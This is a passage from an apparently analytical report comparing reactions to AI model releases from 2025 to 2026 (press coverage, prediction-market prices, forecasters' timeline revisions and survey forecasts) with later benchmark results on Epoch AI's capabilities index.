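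Some press coverage also left out evidence of continued rapid progress. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like AGI. It omitted his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still "proceeding very rapidly", and added it only after he complained.

Others thought language models were still improving but would not lead to AGI. On 9 September, Thane Ruthenis, a member of LessWrong, commented on Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) that rapid progress was "indisputable". Ruthenis was nevertheless surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. This view was compatible with models improving on schedule, and one disappointing launch would be only weak evidence for it.

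### "One more regular step"

Many people who followed each release closely thought GPT-5 was roughly what they should have expected. The policy researcher Samuel Hammond called it "pretty much on trend" and saw no reason to change opinions much in either direction. He pointed out that GPT-5 was a product release, that OpenAI had better models internally, and that the company was still building its largest data centres.

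Daniel Eth, who also writes about AI, argued that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the earlier ones, but that OpenAI had spread it over several releases and most of it had already arrived with o3. Evans reached a similar conclusion on 17 August. He attributed the backlash to how OpenAI had talked about the model and to the decision to call it "5" rather than, say, "4.6".

The forecaster Peter Wildeford made much the same judgement in the title of his review, *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*. OpenAI had concentrated on everyday users, who gained more from a product that was cheaper and easier to use than from higher scores on difficult tests. That choice fits a company with hundreds of millions of customers, but it does not show whether OpenAI could have built a more capable model at a higher price.

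Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* notes that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pre-trained model. This was some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pre-training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, listed three possible reasons: pre-training might have reached its limits, the next increase in scale might be taking longer to get right, or most customers might not need a larger model. The launch could not show which was right, and Hobbhahn thought it justified only a tiny shift towards expecting slower progress.

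Mowshowitz was between the two camps. He thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against very rapid progress but only weak evidence that progress in general would be slower. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that before the launch, someone gives very rapid progress a 20% chance, steady progress 60% and a wall 20%. They expect a modest GPT-5 with 50% probability under very rapid progress, 90% under steady progress and 100% if there is a wall. After seeing a modest GPT-5, they should lower the chance of very rapid progress from 20% to about 12%, but raise the chance of a wall only from 20% to about 24%, and steady progress from 60% to about 64%.

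| Possibility | Before the launch | Chance of a modest GPT-5 | After a modest GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 20% | 50% | 12% |
| Steady progress | 60% | 90% | 64% |
| Wall | 20% | 100% | 24% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by 0.84, the sum of the three products. The probability of very rapid progress falls by two-fifths, while that of a wall rises by only four percentage points, because a modest model was also likely under steady progress. Someone who had read before the launch that GPT-5 would be an incremental model had already made most of this adjustment, and Mowshowitz pointed out that they had little reason to make it again afterward.

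## How well reactions to single releases tracked later capabilities

Many people took GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was slowing. How much one model should change a forecast depends on how much a slowdown would have lowered its score and how much scores vary for other reasons. The ECI allows a rough estimate of both.

### How much one score can show

GPT-5 scored 150.0, which was 2.9 points higher than the 147.1 scored by o3, a model OpenAI had released 113 days earlier. Over 113 days, the expected gain was 4.3 points if the frontier was still advancing by 14 points a year, and 2.2 points if progress had slowed to 7 points a year. The actual gain was closer to the slower trend.

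Suppose that gains vary around either trend with a standard error of 2 points, because the scores are estimates and some models are better than others for their date. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood of a gain g under a trend that predicts a gain m is proportional to:

e^(−(g − m)² / (2 × 2²))

This comes to 0.79 for the faster trend and 0.93 for the slower one, so the result favours a slowdown by about 1.2 to 1. Someone who had given a slowdown a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) should have raised it to about 23% (odds of 0.30).

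The evidence is weak mainly because 113 days is a short time. Even a gain of exactly 2.2 points, the amount expected on the slower trend, would have favoured the slowdown by only 1.8 to 1. With the same error, a result exactly on that trend would favour the slowdown by 4.6 to 1 after six months and by more than 400 to 1 after a year.

The 2-point error is an assumption. Epoch AI gives o3 a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, which suggests a measurement error of about 1 point. The rest of the 2 points allows for differences between models. If the total error were 1 point, the ratio would be about 2 to 1 and the probability of a slowdown would rise to 33%.

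The choice of starting point matters even more. Before GPT-5, o3-pro held the record, with a score of 147.5 in June 2025. GPT-5 beat it by 2.5 points in 58 days, while the two trends predict gains of 2.2 and 1.1. Measured from o3-pro, the launch was slight evidence against a slowdown, and the 20% should have fallen to about 17%. Because the result changes direction depending on whether o3 or o3-pro is the starting point, it cannot support much of a conclusion either way.

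### The records after GPT-5

The table compares each later record with what the two trends predict, starting from GPT-5's score. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*).

| Model | Release | ECI | At 14 points a year | At 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
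| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.3 | 151.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.0 | 152.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 154.8 | 152.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.0 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.1 | 154.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.9 | 155.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 | 155.9 |
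| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 or 169 | 165.0 | 157.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 167.6 | 158.8 |

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as new results come in. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Epoch AI's November figure was 169. Claude Fable 5's score also changed. ProPakistani, a news site, reported it as 161 in June, and it was about 162.5 in Epoch AI's September data.

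The evidence for a slowdown was strongest two months after GPT-5's launch, when newspapers had largely stopped covering the release, and it had mostly disappeared two months later. GPT-5 Pro was barely better than GPT-5 and fell below even the slower trend. Someone who started with the same 20% chance of a slowdown and compared GPT-5 Pro with o3 would have raised it to about 52% in early October. The same comparison gives 24% with Gemini 3 Pro in November and 6% with GPT-5.2 Pro in December.

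GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Epoch AI's straight line through the record scores of reasoning models is at 150.1 on that day. Epoch AI fitted the line with data up to June 2026, including scores not yet available at the release, but the records available by August 2025 give a similar slope. The top score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 147.5 for o3-pro in nine months, or nearly 15 points a year.

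If the frontier had grown by 7 points a year, it would have reached about 159 by November 2026, a level GPT-5.5 Pro had already passed in April. At 14 points a year, it would have reached 168. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart and colleagues note was higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. That score was also at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174.

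We can test the claim that progress sped up in the same way as the claim that it slowed. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 by 5 points a little over two months later. The expected gain over that time is 2.6 points at a pace of 14 points a year and 5.1 at a pace of 28. With an error of 2 points, the result is about twice as likely at the faster pace, which would raise a 20% belief in that pace to 34%. This is stronger evidence than GPT-5 provided for a slowdown, but it would not convince a sceptic. The long run of scores since late 2025 is better evidence of a faster pace, as is GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from a different company that reached about the same level within weeks.

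### What traders made of later releases

Of the late-2025 releases, Gemini 3 Pro was followed by the largest documented price rise. Fortune (2025) reported that the model quickly took first place on Arena with a record score. On Kalshi's market for the best model at the end of 2025, Google's price rose to more than 91% shortly after the release, according to The Deep View. A blog post by the software company Powerdrill, *Best AI at the End of 2025?*, instead describes a gradual rise from about 40% in August to over 75% in December. Its August figure is well below the 57% that Kalshi showed on 18 August, so its account of the rise is probably rough.

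Traders had expected Google to do well. Before Gemini 3 came out, the technology site Aigazine reported a Polymarket price of 77% for Google at the end of the year. Powerdrill's *Best AI this month?* gives 92.3% for the end of November, at a time when Google's best model was still Gemini 2.5 Pro. A contract that costs 92.3 cents can gain at most 7.7 cents, so its price could rise only slightly, however good the new model was.

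After Gemini 3 Pro's release, Fortune wondered whether Google might come to dominate AI after all. Evans (2025), in *23 November 2025*, instead expected another leading model in a month or two, and GPT-5.2 Pro did pass Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI after 23 days. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page ranks the model first of 147 at its release but 59th of 248 about a year later. Prediction-market traders expected Google's lead to last much longer. In December they still had Google as the favourite for March and June 2026, but Anthropic won both months.

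Traders had made similar mistakes earlier in 2025. After DeepSeek released R1 in January, the price of a contract on a Chinese model reaching first place rose above 40%. By late December it was about 2%, according to The Deep View. R1 was 3 points below the best American model on the ECI when it came out, and by December the best Chinese model was almost 9 points behind. xAI's price for the end of the year reached 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, and then fell behind Google's.

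Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro and scored 150.0, about the same as GPT-5 and 3 points below the record. That score gave no sign of a turning point, but Anthropic later treated the release as one possible start of its own acceleration. Rankings and records don't show when a company behind the frontier starts to improve faster.

The first Claude Mythos model, Mythos Preview, shows the problem more clearly. People learned of it from a data leak on 26 March 2026, and 900 traders traded a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would release it by the end of April. The rule, which Struct reproduces, counted only a release to the general public. Mythos Preview did more than any other release to persuade people of a speed-up, but it affected neither of the two public measures that traders and forecasters were most likely to check. The contract on the best model at the end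 of April went to Anthropic, but DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* lists the winning model as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. Mythos Preview is also missing from Epoch AI's table, although Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists it at 159.2 on Anthropic's separate version of the index.

In June, traders could bet on the next Mythos model's debut score on Arena. One Struct page shows contracts at 81% for at least 1,520 points and about 64% for at least 1,530. On a slightly later Struct page, the 1,530 contract had risen to 97%, while Anthropic's chance of having the best model at the end of the month had fallen from 91% to 85%. Traders had become more confident of a high score, so it would have been wrong to read the fall in Anthropic's price as bad news about AI progress. A Struct page from after the debut shows the 1,530 contract at 100% and the 1,540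 contract at zero, so the model scored between 1,530 and 1,540.

### GPT-6 Astra

Prices on GPT-6's release date fell partly because the model was so capable, though someone who saw only the prices might have guessed that training had gone badly. In December 2025, traders gave it a 49% chance of launching by the end of June 2026, but it did not launch by then. By July they gave it about a 78% chance of launching by the end of September. On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the release because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities. By 19 August the chance of a launch by the end of September had fallen to 72%, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

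OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and called it a new generation of intelligence. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Traders still did not expect OpenAI to lead. On 27 September, *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) listed Polymarket prices of 75% for Anthropic and 9% for OpenAI to have the best model at the end of 2026. By 13 October, OpenAI's price to have the best model at the end of that month was below 1%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026).

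OpenAI held the ECI record at the time, but the contract depended on Arena's votes. A trader who thought GPT-6 Astra was the most capable model could still have been right to sell OpenAI's contract.

Google's price for October changed far more, rising from 8% on 27 September to 70% on 13 October, and Google won. Anyone who bought at 8 cents and held the contract until it paid out made a profit of more than eleven times their stake. In the same month, Meta's price more than doubled after the company released Muse Wonder, but only from about 1.5% to 3.5%, and the contract still had almost no chance of paying.

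### Reactions and results side by side

The last column of the table shows how much the ECI record had risen 3, 6 and 12 months after each release. At 14 points a year, the rises would be 3.5, 7 and 14 points. An empty cell means no documented price or result exists, and a dash in the last column means too little time has passed.

| Release | Price reaction | What people took it to mean | Result | Later rise in ECI record |
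|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Chinese model to reach first place: above 40% | China might take the lead | About 2% by December | 4.4 / 4.8 / 12.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI to lead at year-end: 25% to 20% | Scaling had stalled | Google ahead days before the deadline | 0.3 / 6.2 / 12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google to lead at year-end: above 91% | Google was back in front | Google ahead days before the deadline | 3.2 / 8.7 / 20.9 |
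| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | | Later, a possible start of Anthropic's speed-up | | 3.2 / 8.7 / 20.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | | Progress had sped up | Anthropic won April with an older model | 3.9 / 10.5 / – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI to lead at year-end: 9% after three weeks | OpenAI claimed a new generation | Google won October, year-end contract still open | 5 / – / – |

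Traders were usually right about who would lead within the next few weeks. They turned against OpenAI in August 2025, stayed with Google at the end of that year and backed Anthropic in June 2026. This is a modest achievement, because the leaderboard is public and whoever leads a month before a deadline often stays ahead. The 8% chance they gave Google in late September 2026 shows that their forecasts can fail even a month ahead.

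Over longer periods they tended to bet that a company that had just released a strong model would stay strong. They overrated DeepSeek after R1, xAI after Grok 3 and Google after Gemini 3. Anthropic's 75% for the end of 2026 may also be too high, since a Google model was first on Arena in late November. Evans did better by assuming that another company would soon take the lead.

Pessimists wrongly inferred a general slowdown from GPT-5. The ECI record rose by 12.5 points in the following year, almost the same as in the year after DeepSeek-R1, which had caused alarm about how fast AI was moving. But the rise in the first three months after GPT-5 was only 0.3 points, the smallest in the table, so that autumn the pessimists had some reason to think they were right.

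The claim that Mythos Preview showed progress speeding up has held up better, although the speed-up took longer to appear in public scores. By June the record score was only about a point above the trend that started from GPT-5. The gap became large in the autumn, and its cause is still disputed. People who announced an acceleration in April relied on one model and Anthropic's own data, about six months before there was evidence anyone could check.

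### Few cases and several indexes

Six releases are too few to measure anyone's forecasting skill. They are also unrepresentative, because journalists mostly report prices when they move a lot or when the model is famous. The later rises overlap too, since mostly the same records followed GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The table therefore covers about two years of progress, measured from several starting dates.

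Depending on the index, independent testers' figures could also support calling the same release a leap, a standstill or a cost saving. On Lee's ECI figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. That was a fast gain for two months, mostly from mathematics. On software engineering alone, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put both OpenAI models at 61 on its Intelligence Index, 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1. On its index for coding agents, GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and used a third as many tokens.

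*AI models are outperforming expectations*, from CivAI, an organisation that demonstrates AI capabilities to the public, compared models with METR's long-run trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were both one to three months ahead of that trend. GPT-5 had fallen short of the median forecast, but its result was not evidence of a return to the slower seven-month pace.

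Neither measure shows that the newer models do better work in an ordinary job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The study compares models with people at one date, so it does not show whether usefulness has grown more slowly than scores.

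These results are a poor test of whether traders expected AI progress to continue, because nearly all the money was bet on which company would lead. Commentators, not traders, made the failed forecast of a slowdown, but the markets also deserve no credit for foreseeing continued progress.

### Questions that would have tested the trend

A contract about the pace of progress needs a threshold that separates the slower trend from the faster one. One year after GPT-5, the ECI record would be 157 on the slower trend and 164 on the faster one, so the best threshold is halfway between, at 160.5. With an error of 2 points, the record has a 96% chance of passing that threshold on the faster trend and a 4% chance on the slower one.

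| Belief in a slowdown | Fair price for 160.5 within a year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 78 cents |
| 23% | 75 cents |
| 80% | 22 cents |

A trader who made the calculation for GPT-5 and o3 would have lowered the price by only 3 cents on launch day. A trader who agreed with the most pessimistic commentators would have sold at any price above 22 cents, and everyone could have seen how much the two disagreed. GPT-5.5 Pro would have settled the contract in April 2026, more than three months before the deadline.

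The threshold must be neither too easy nor out of reach. Polymarket had a contract on whether any Gemini 3 model would score at least 1,600 on Arena by the end of 2025, and Struct lists 327 traders and $80,000 of volume for it. The leading score was 1,539 in November 2026, so a contract that far above the frontier would have been worth almost nothing on either trend. With a series of thresholds, like those for the next Mythos model's debut, nobody has to guess the right one.

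The rule also has to specify a fixed edition of the index. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 3 points, more than two months of progress at 14 points a year, so a contract that didn't specify which score counted could pay out either way. For the same reason, it would help to settle contracts using the average of several indexes instead of one.

A forecasting question should cover models from every company, including companies still unknown when trading opens. Kalshi has a market on which company will lead LiveBench's coding scores at the end of 2026, described in 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents in August, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median of 35%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that an unlisted company would win, which would make all nine contracts worthless. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* solved this with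 an "Other" option, but nobody had traded that option when the listed prices added up to 149%. A well-written question is of little use until someone pays people to trade on it or answer it, for instance with a prize or a subsidy for those who offer to buy and sell.

Scores over time would still not show whether extra compute brings smaller gains than it used to. Testing that requires a conditional question, such as whether the next model that a company trains with at least 10^27 operations will have a loss no higher than the curve fitted to its smaller models predicts. The company would have to publish the curve beforehand. A test built from paid work would be a better subject for a question about usefulness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, and the best model on Epoch AI's page has since reached 41%. In a contract on when a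 model will complete half of those projects, people could err by guessing too early or too late.

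## How forecasters revised their dates, and how accurate they have been

Some forecasters publish dates for AI milestones and explain why they change them. Their revisions show how knowledgeable people interpreted GPT-5 and later releases and, unlike market prices, aren't complicated by a resolution rule. Most of these forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

### Why dates moved later in 2025

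In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published a revised forecast of when AI will be able to do all the work of improving AI, including the research, without people. At the start of 2025, he had given this a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered those figures to 15% and 45%.

Greenblatt had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might cause a sudden jump in 2025, possibly to a time horizon of 8 hours by August. That would have been almost two doublings beyond the 2 hours and 15 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5. He calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Progress was therefore about 50% faster than its historical rate, but slower than he had thought it might be. The results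 were also consistent with a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Full automation by 2029 would probably require models that could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. For that, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, which he gave a 25% chance. Even then, he thought going from such models to automating all research engineering would probably take more than a year.

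Greenblatt thinks the same results made it less likely that AI had levelled off soon after GPT-4, because progress was on or above trend. This partly explains why his probability for 2033 fell much less than his probability for 2029. His evidence covered all the major releases of that year, though one reader asked whether he was reacting too strongly to GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run.

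Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, who published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, moved their dates later for a different reason. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that their first model left out the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Correcting this made their dates one to two years later, regardless of what they thought of GPT-5.

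According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, The Guardian, The Washington Post and others made its authors' change of mind look larger than it was by comparing their old most likely year with a new median. The median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. It usually falls later than the most likely year, because an event can be delayed by decades but can't happen before today. The comparison would therefore make even an unchanged forecast seem to have moved later.

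### The Metaculus dates

Metaculus gives a longer record of opinion. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked its users to predict when a single system would meet several conditions. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of the page, these include passing a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose the system, answering at least 90% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, and assembling a complicated model car using robotic hardware. The predicted date therefore depends on robotics as well as language models.

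The table combines dated copies of the Metaculus page with a figure that Wiblin gives for January 2026.

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | 8.0 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
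| Late October 2026 | November 2030 | 4.0 |

The median forecast moved three and a half years later between February and October 2025. Wiblin puts the median at July 2031 at the start of 2025, which would make the change over the year about two years and four months. The table has no figure from between February and October, so it doesn't show how much of the change came after GPT-5. By late October 2026, Metaculus users had reversed most or all of the change.

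These changes look larger as dates than as probabilities. At the end of October 2025, users gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2033. A straight line between those points gives about a 33% chance by April 2030, down from the 50% they gave in February. The same calculation using the October 2026 forecast gives about 44%. So when the median moved just over three years later, the chance of arrival by April 2030 fell by about 17 percentage points, and when the median moved about two and a half years earlier, that chance rose by about 11.

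The dates for a lower standard moved less. In December 2024, the median forecast in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was December 2026. It was October 2027 at the end of October 2025, and September 2027 in October 2026. In October 2026, users placed a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may have thought that an existing model would qualify, and others may not have updated old forecasts.

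### Why dates moved sooner in 2026

Opinion began to change with coding agents in late 2025. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said he expected making them work to take a decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that opinion reversed when he was about to publish his explanation of why forecasters had moved their dates later. He attributes the reversal to Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers found they could trust with substantial projects.

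By spring 2026 Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to about 26%, almost exactly what it had been before 2025. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he explains that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Codex and then Claude Opus 4.6 all exceeded his expectations. A single good model would not have changed his mind much, he writes, because some releases are always better than others. He now expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, having previously expected it to be slower.

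Greenblatt's largest error concerned software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. An AI agent can write its own tests for such a task, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so it can recover from early mistakes. He had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's set, and now thought it was about 20 times as long. In his own trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, although the code was poor. Agents still had bad judgement about which ideas to pursue, and he thought their judgement was improving more slowly.

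Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also revised their dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from their research group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a slightly harder milestone was 2030, so he too had returned to roughly his original date.

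Kokotajlo changed two important inputs. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years of work to one. A simple exponential shows roughly how much each change matters. If the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, three years of work is 12 doublings away, which would take 66 months at the old pace. The faster pace reduces this to 48 months, and the lower requirement reduces it further to 42. Measurements of the pace can support the first change, but the second depends on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6.

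Wiblin moved his own dates about a year earlier. In January he had argued that longer reasoning accounted for most of the recent gains and would soon make AI too expensive. He withdrew much of this after a Redwood Research analysis found that the cost of running AI on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the cost of human labor. He did not count the four-month doubling of the time horizon as a reason to move his dates, because he had already expected it.

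### Did forecasters overreact?

Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. If they expect to become more optimistic next month, they already have a reason to be more optimistic today. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which compares forecasts from well-known researchers and groups, gives some reason to doubt that they meet this standard. Only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. FutureSearch's author also admitted to having a feeling about which way the next change would go.

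The forecasters all saw the same models, so moving together is not in itself an error. The total size of their changes is a better test of overreaction. If someone starts with a probability p that an event will happen and updates correctly, the squares of their changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the outcome is known. Forecasters who overreact to news will tend to exceed this total.

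Greenblatt started at 25%, so the expected total of his squared changes is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. He moved from 25% to 15% and then to 26%, which gives 0.10² + 0.11², or about 0.022. That is about 12% of the expected total, after roughly 30% of the four years. For Metaculus's probability of general AI by April 2030, the expected total is 0.25, and the squares of the two large changes add up to about 0.041, or 16%, after about a third of the time. Smaller changes in between would raise both percentages, and Greenblatt says that his views shift from week to week. Still, these figures don't suggest that Greenblatt or the Metaculus forecasters overreacted.

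The forecasters' 2025 revisions were therefore mostly reasonable, even though they later reversed them. Greenblatt had thought a large jump might happen, and by August it had not. His mistake was expecting the time horizon to grow more slowly than it did. The commentators who concluded from GPT-5 that progress had stalled changed their views much more, on less evidence.

Greenblatt's 2026 revision is harder to assess because most of it rests on expectations that nobody can check yet. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the faster trend in the time horizon would bring month-long tasks only about six months closer than in Greenblatt's August post, yet Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved about two years earlier. Greenblatt replied that he also expected AI to speed up research more, and faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon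 to start sooner.

### Forecasts for 2025 compared with the results

Nobody can score forecasts for 2030 yet, but a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked for predictions that could be checked at the end of 2025. The 421 participants came mainly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The group was therefore well informed, but more inclined than most people to expect rapid progress.

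| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
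| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark figures in the second column include o3, whose results OpenAI announced while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and the work of human experts scores 1. The RE-Bench result is less certain than the others because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

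Across the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a prediction of no change would have missed by 30. The main exception to this large gap was SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast missed by 7 points and a prediction of no change would have missed by 9. Many participants had expected scores to keep rising until they approached the maximum.

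Epoch AI suggests two reasons why participants underestimated Cybench scores. Some relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these might suggest their models could carry out serious cyberattacks.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. This was partly because the survey's starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. If models had been getting better at tests without becoming more useful, forecasters should have been more likely to overestimate revenue than test scores.

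Participants were less accurate in predicting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, though this is based on only three questions.

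People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate at forecasting the next year's benchmark scores as people who expected such machines later. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence that someone's date for general AI is right, since people can agree about the scores but disagree about how much they matter.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger and more varied panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's second survey, described in *Wave 2* (2025), had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and policy think tank staff.

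Panel members changed their forecasts only slightly after GPT-5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026 for the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

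The panel's dates for AGI are much later than those on Metaculus. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This standard is demanding, but unlike Metaculus's, it does not require robotics, so definitions alone probably don't explain a gap of nearly two decades.

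One short-term forecast had almost come true before the survey closed. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model about two weeks before the survey began, so panel members could have known that a large improvement was coming.

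Forecasters in an earlier group had also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the results on three AI benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
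| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. General forecasting skill therefore did not keep superforecasters from making large errors about AI. On the newer panel, superforecasters have since revised their forecasts more than experts have. They expect an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2028, while experts expect it by 2030.

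### Simple extrapolation

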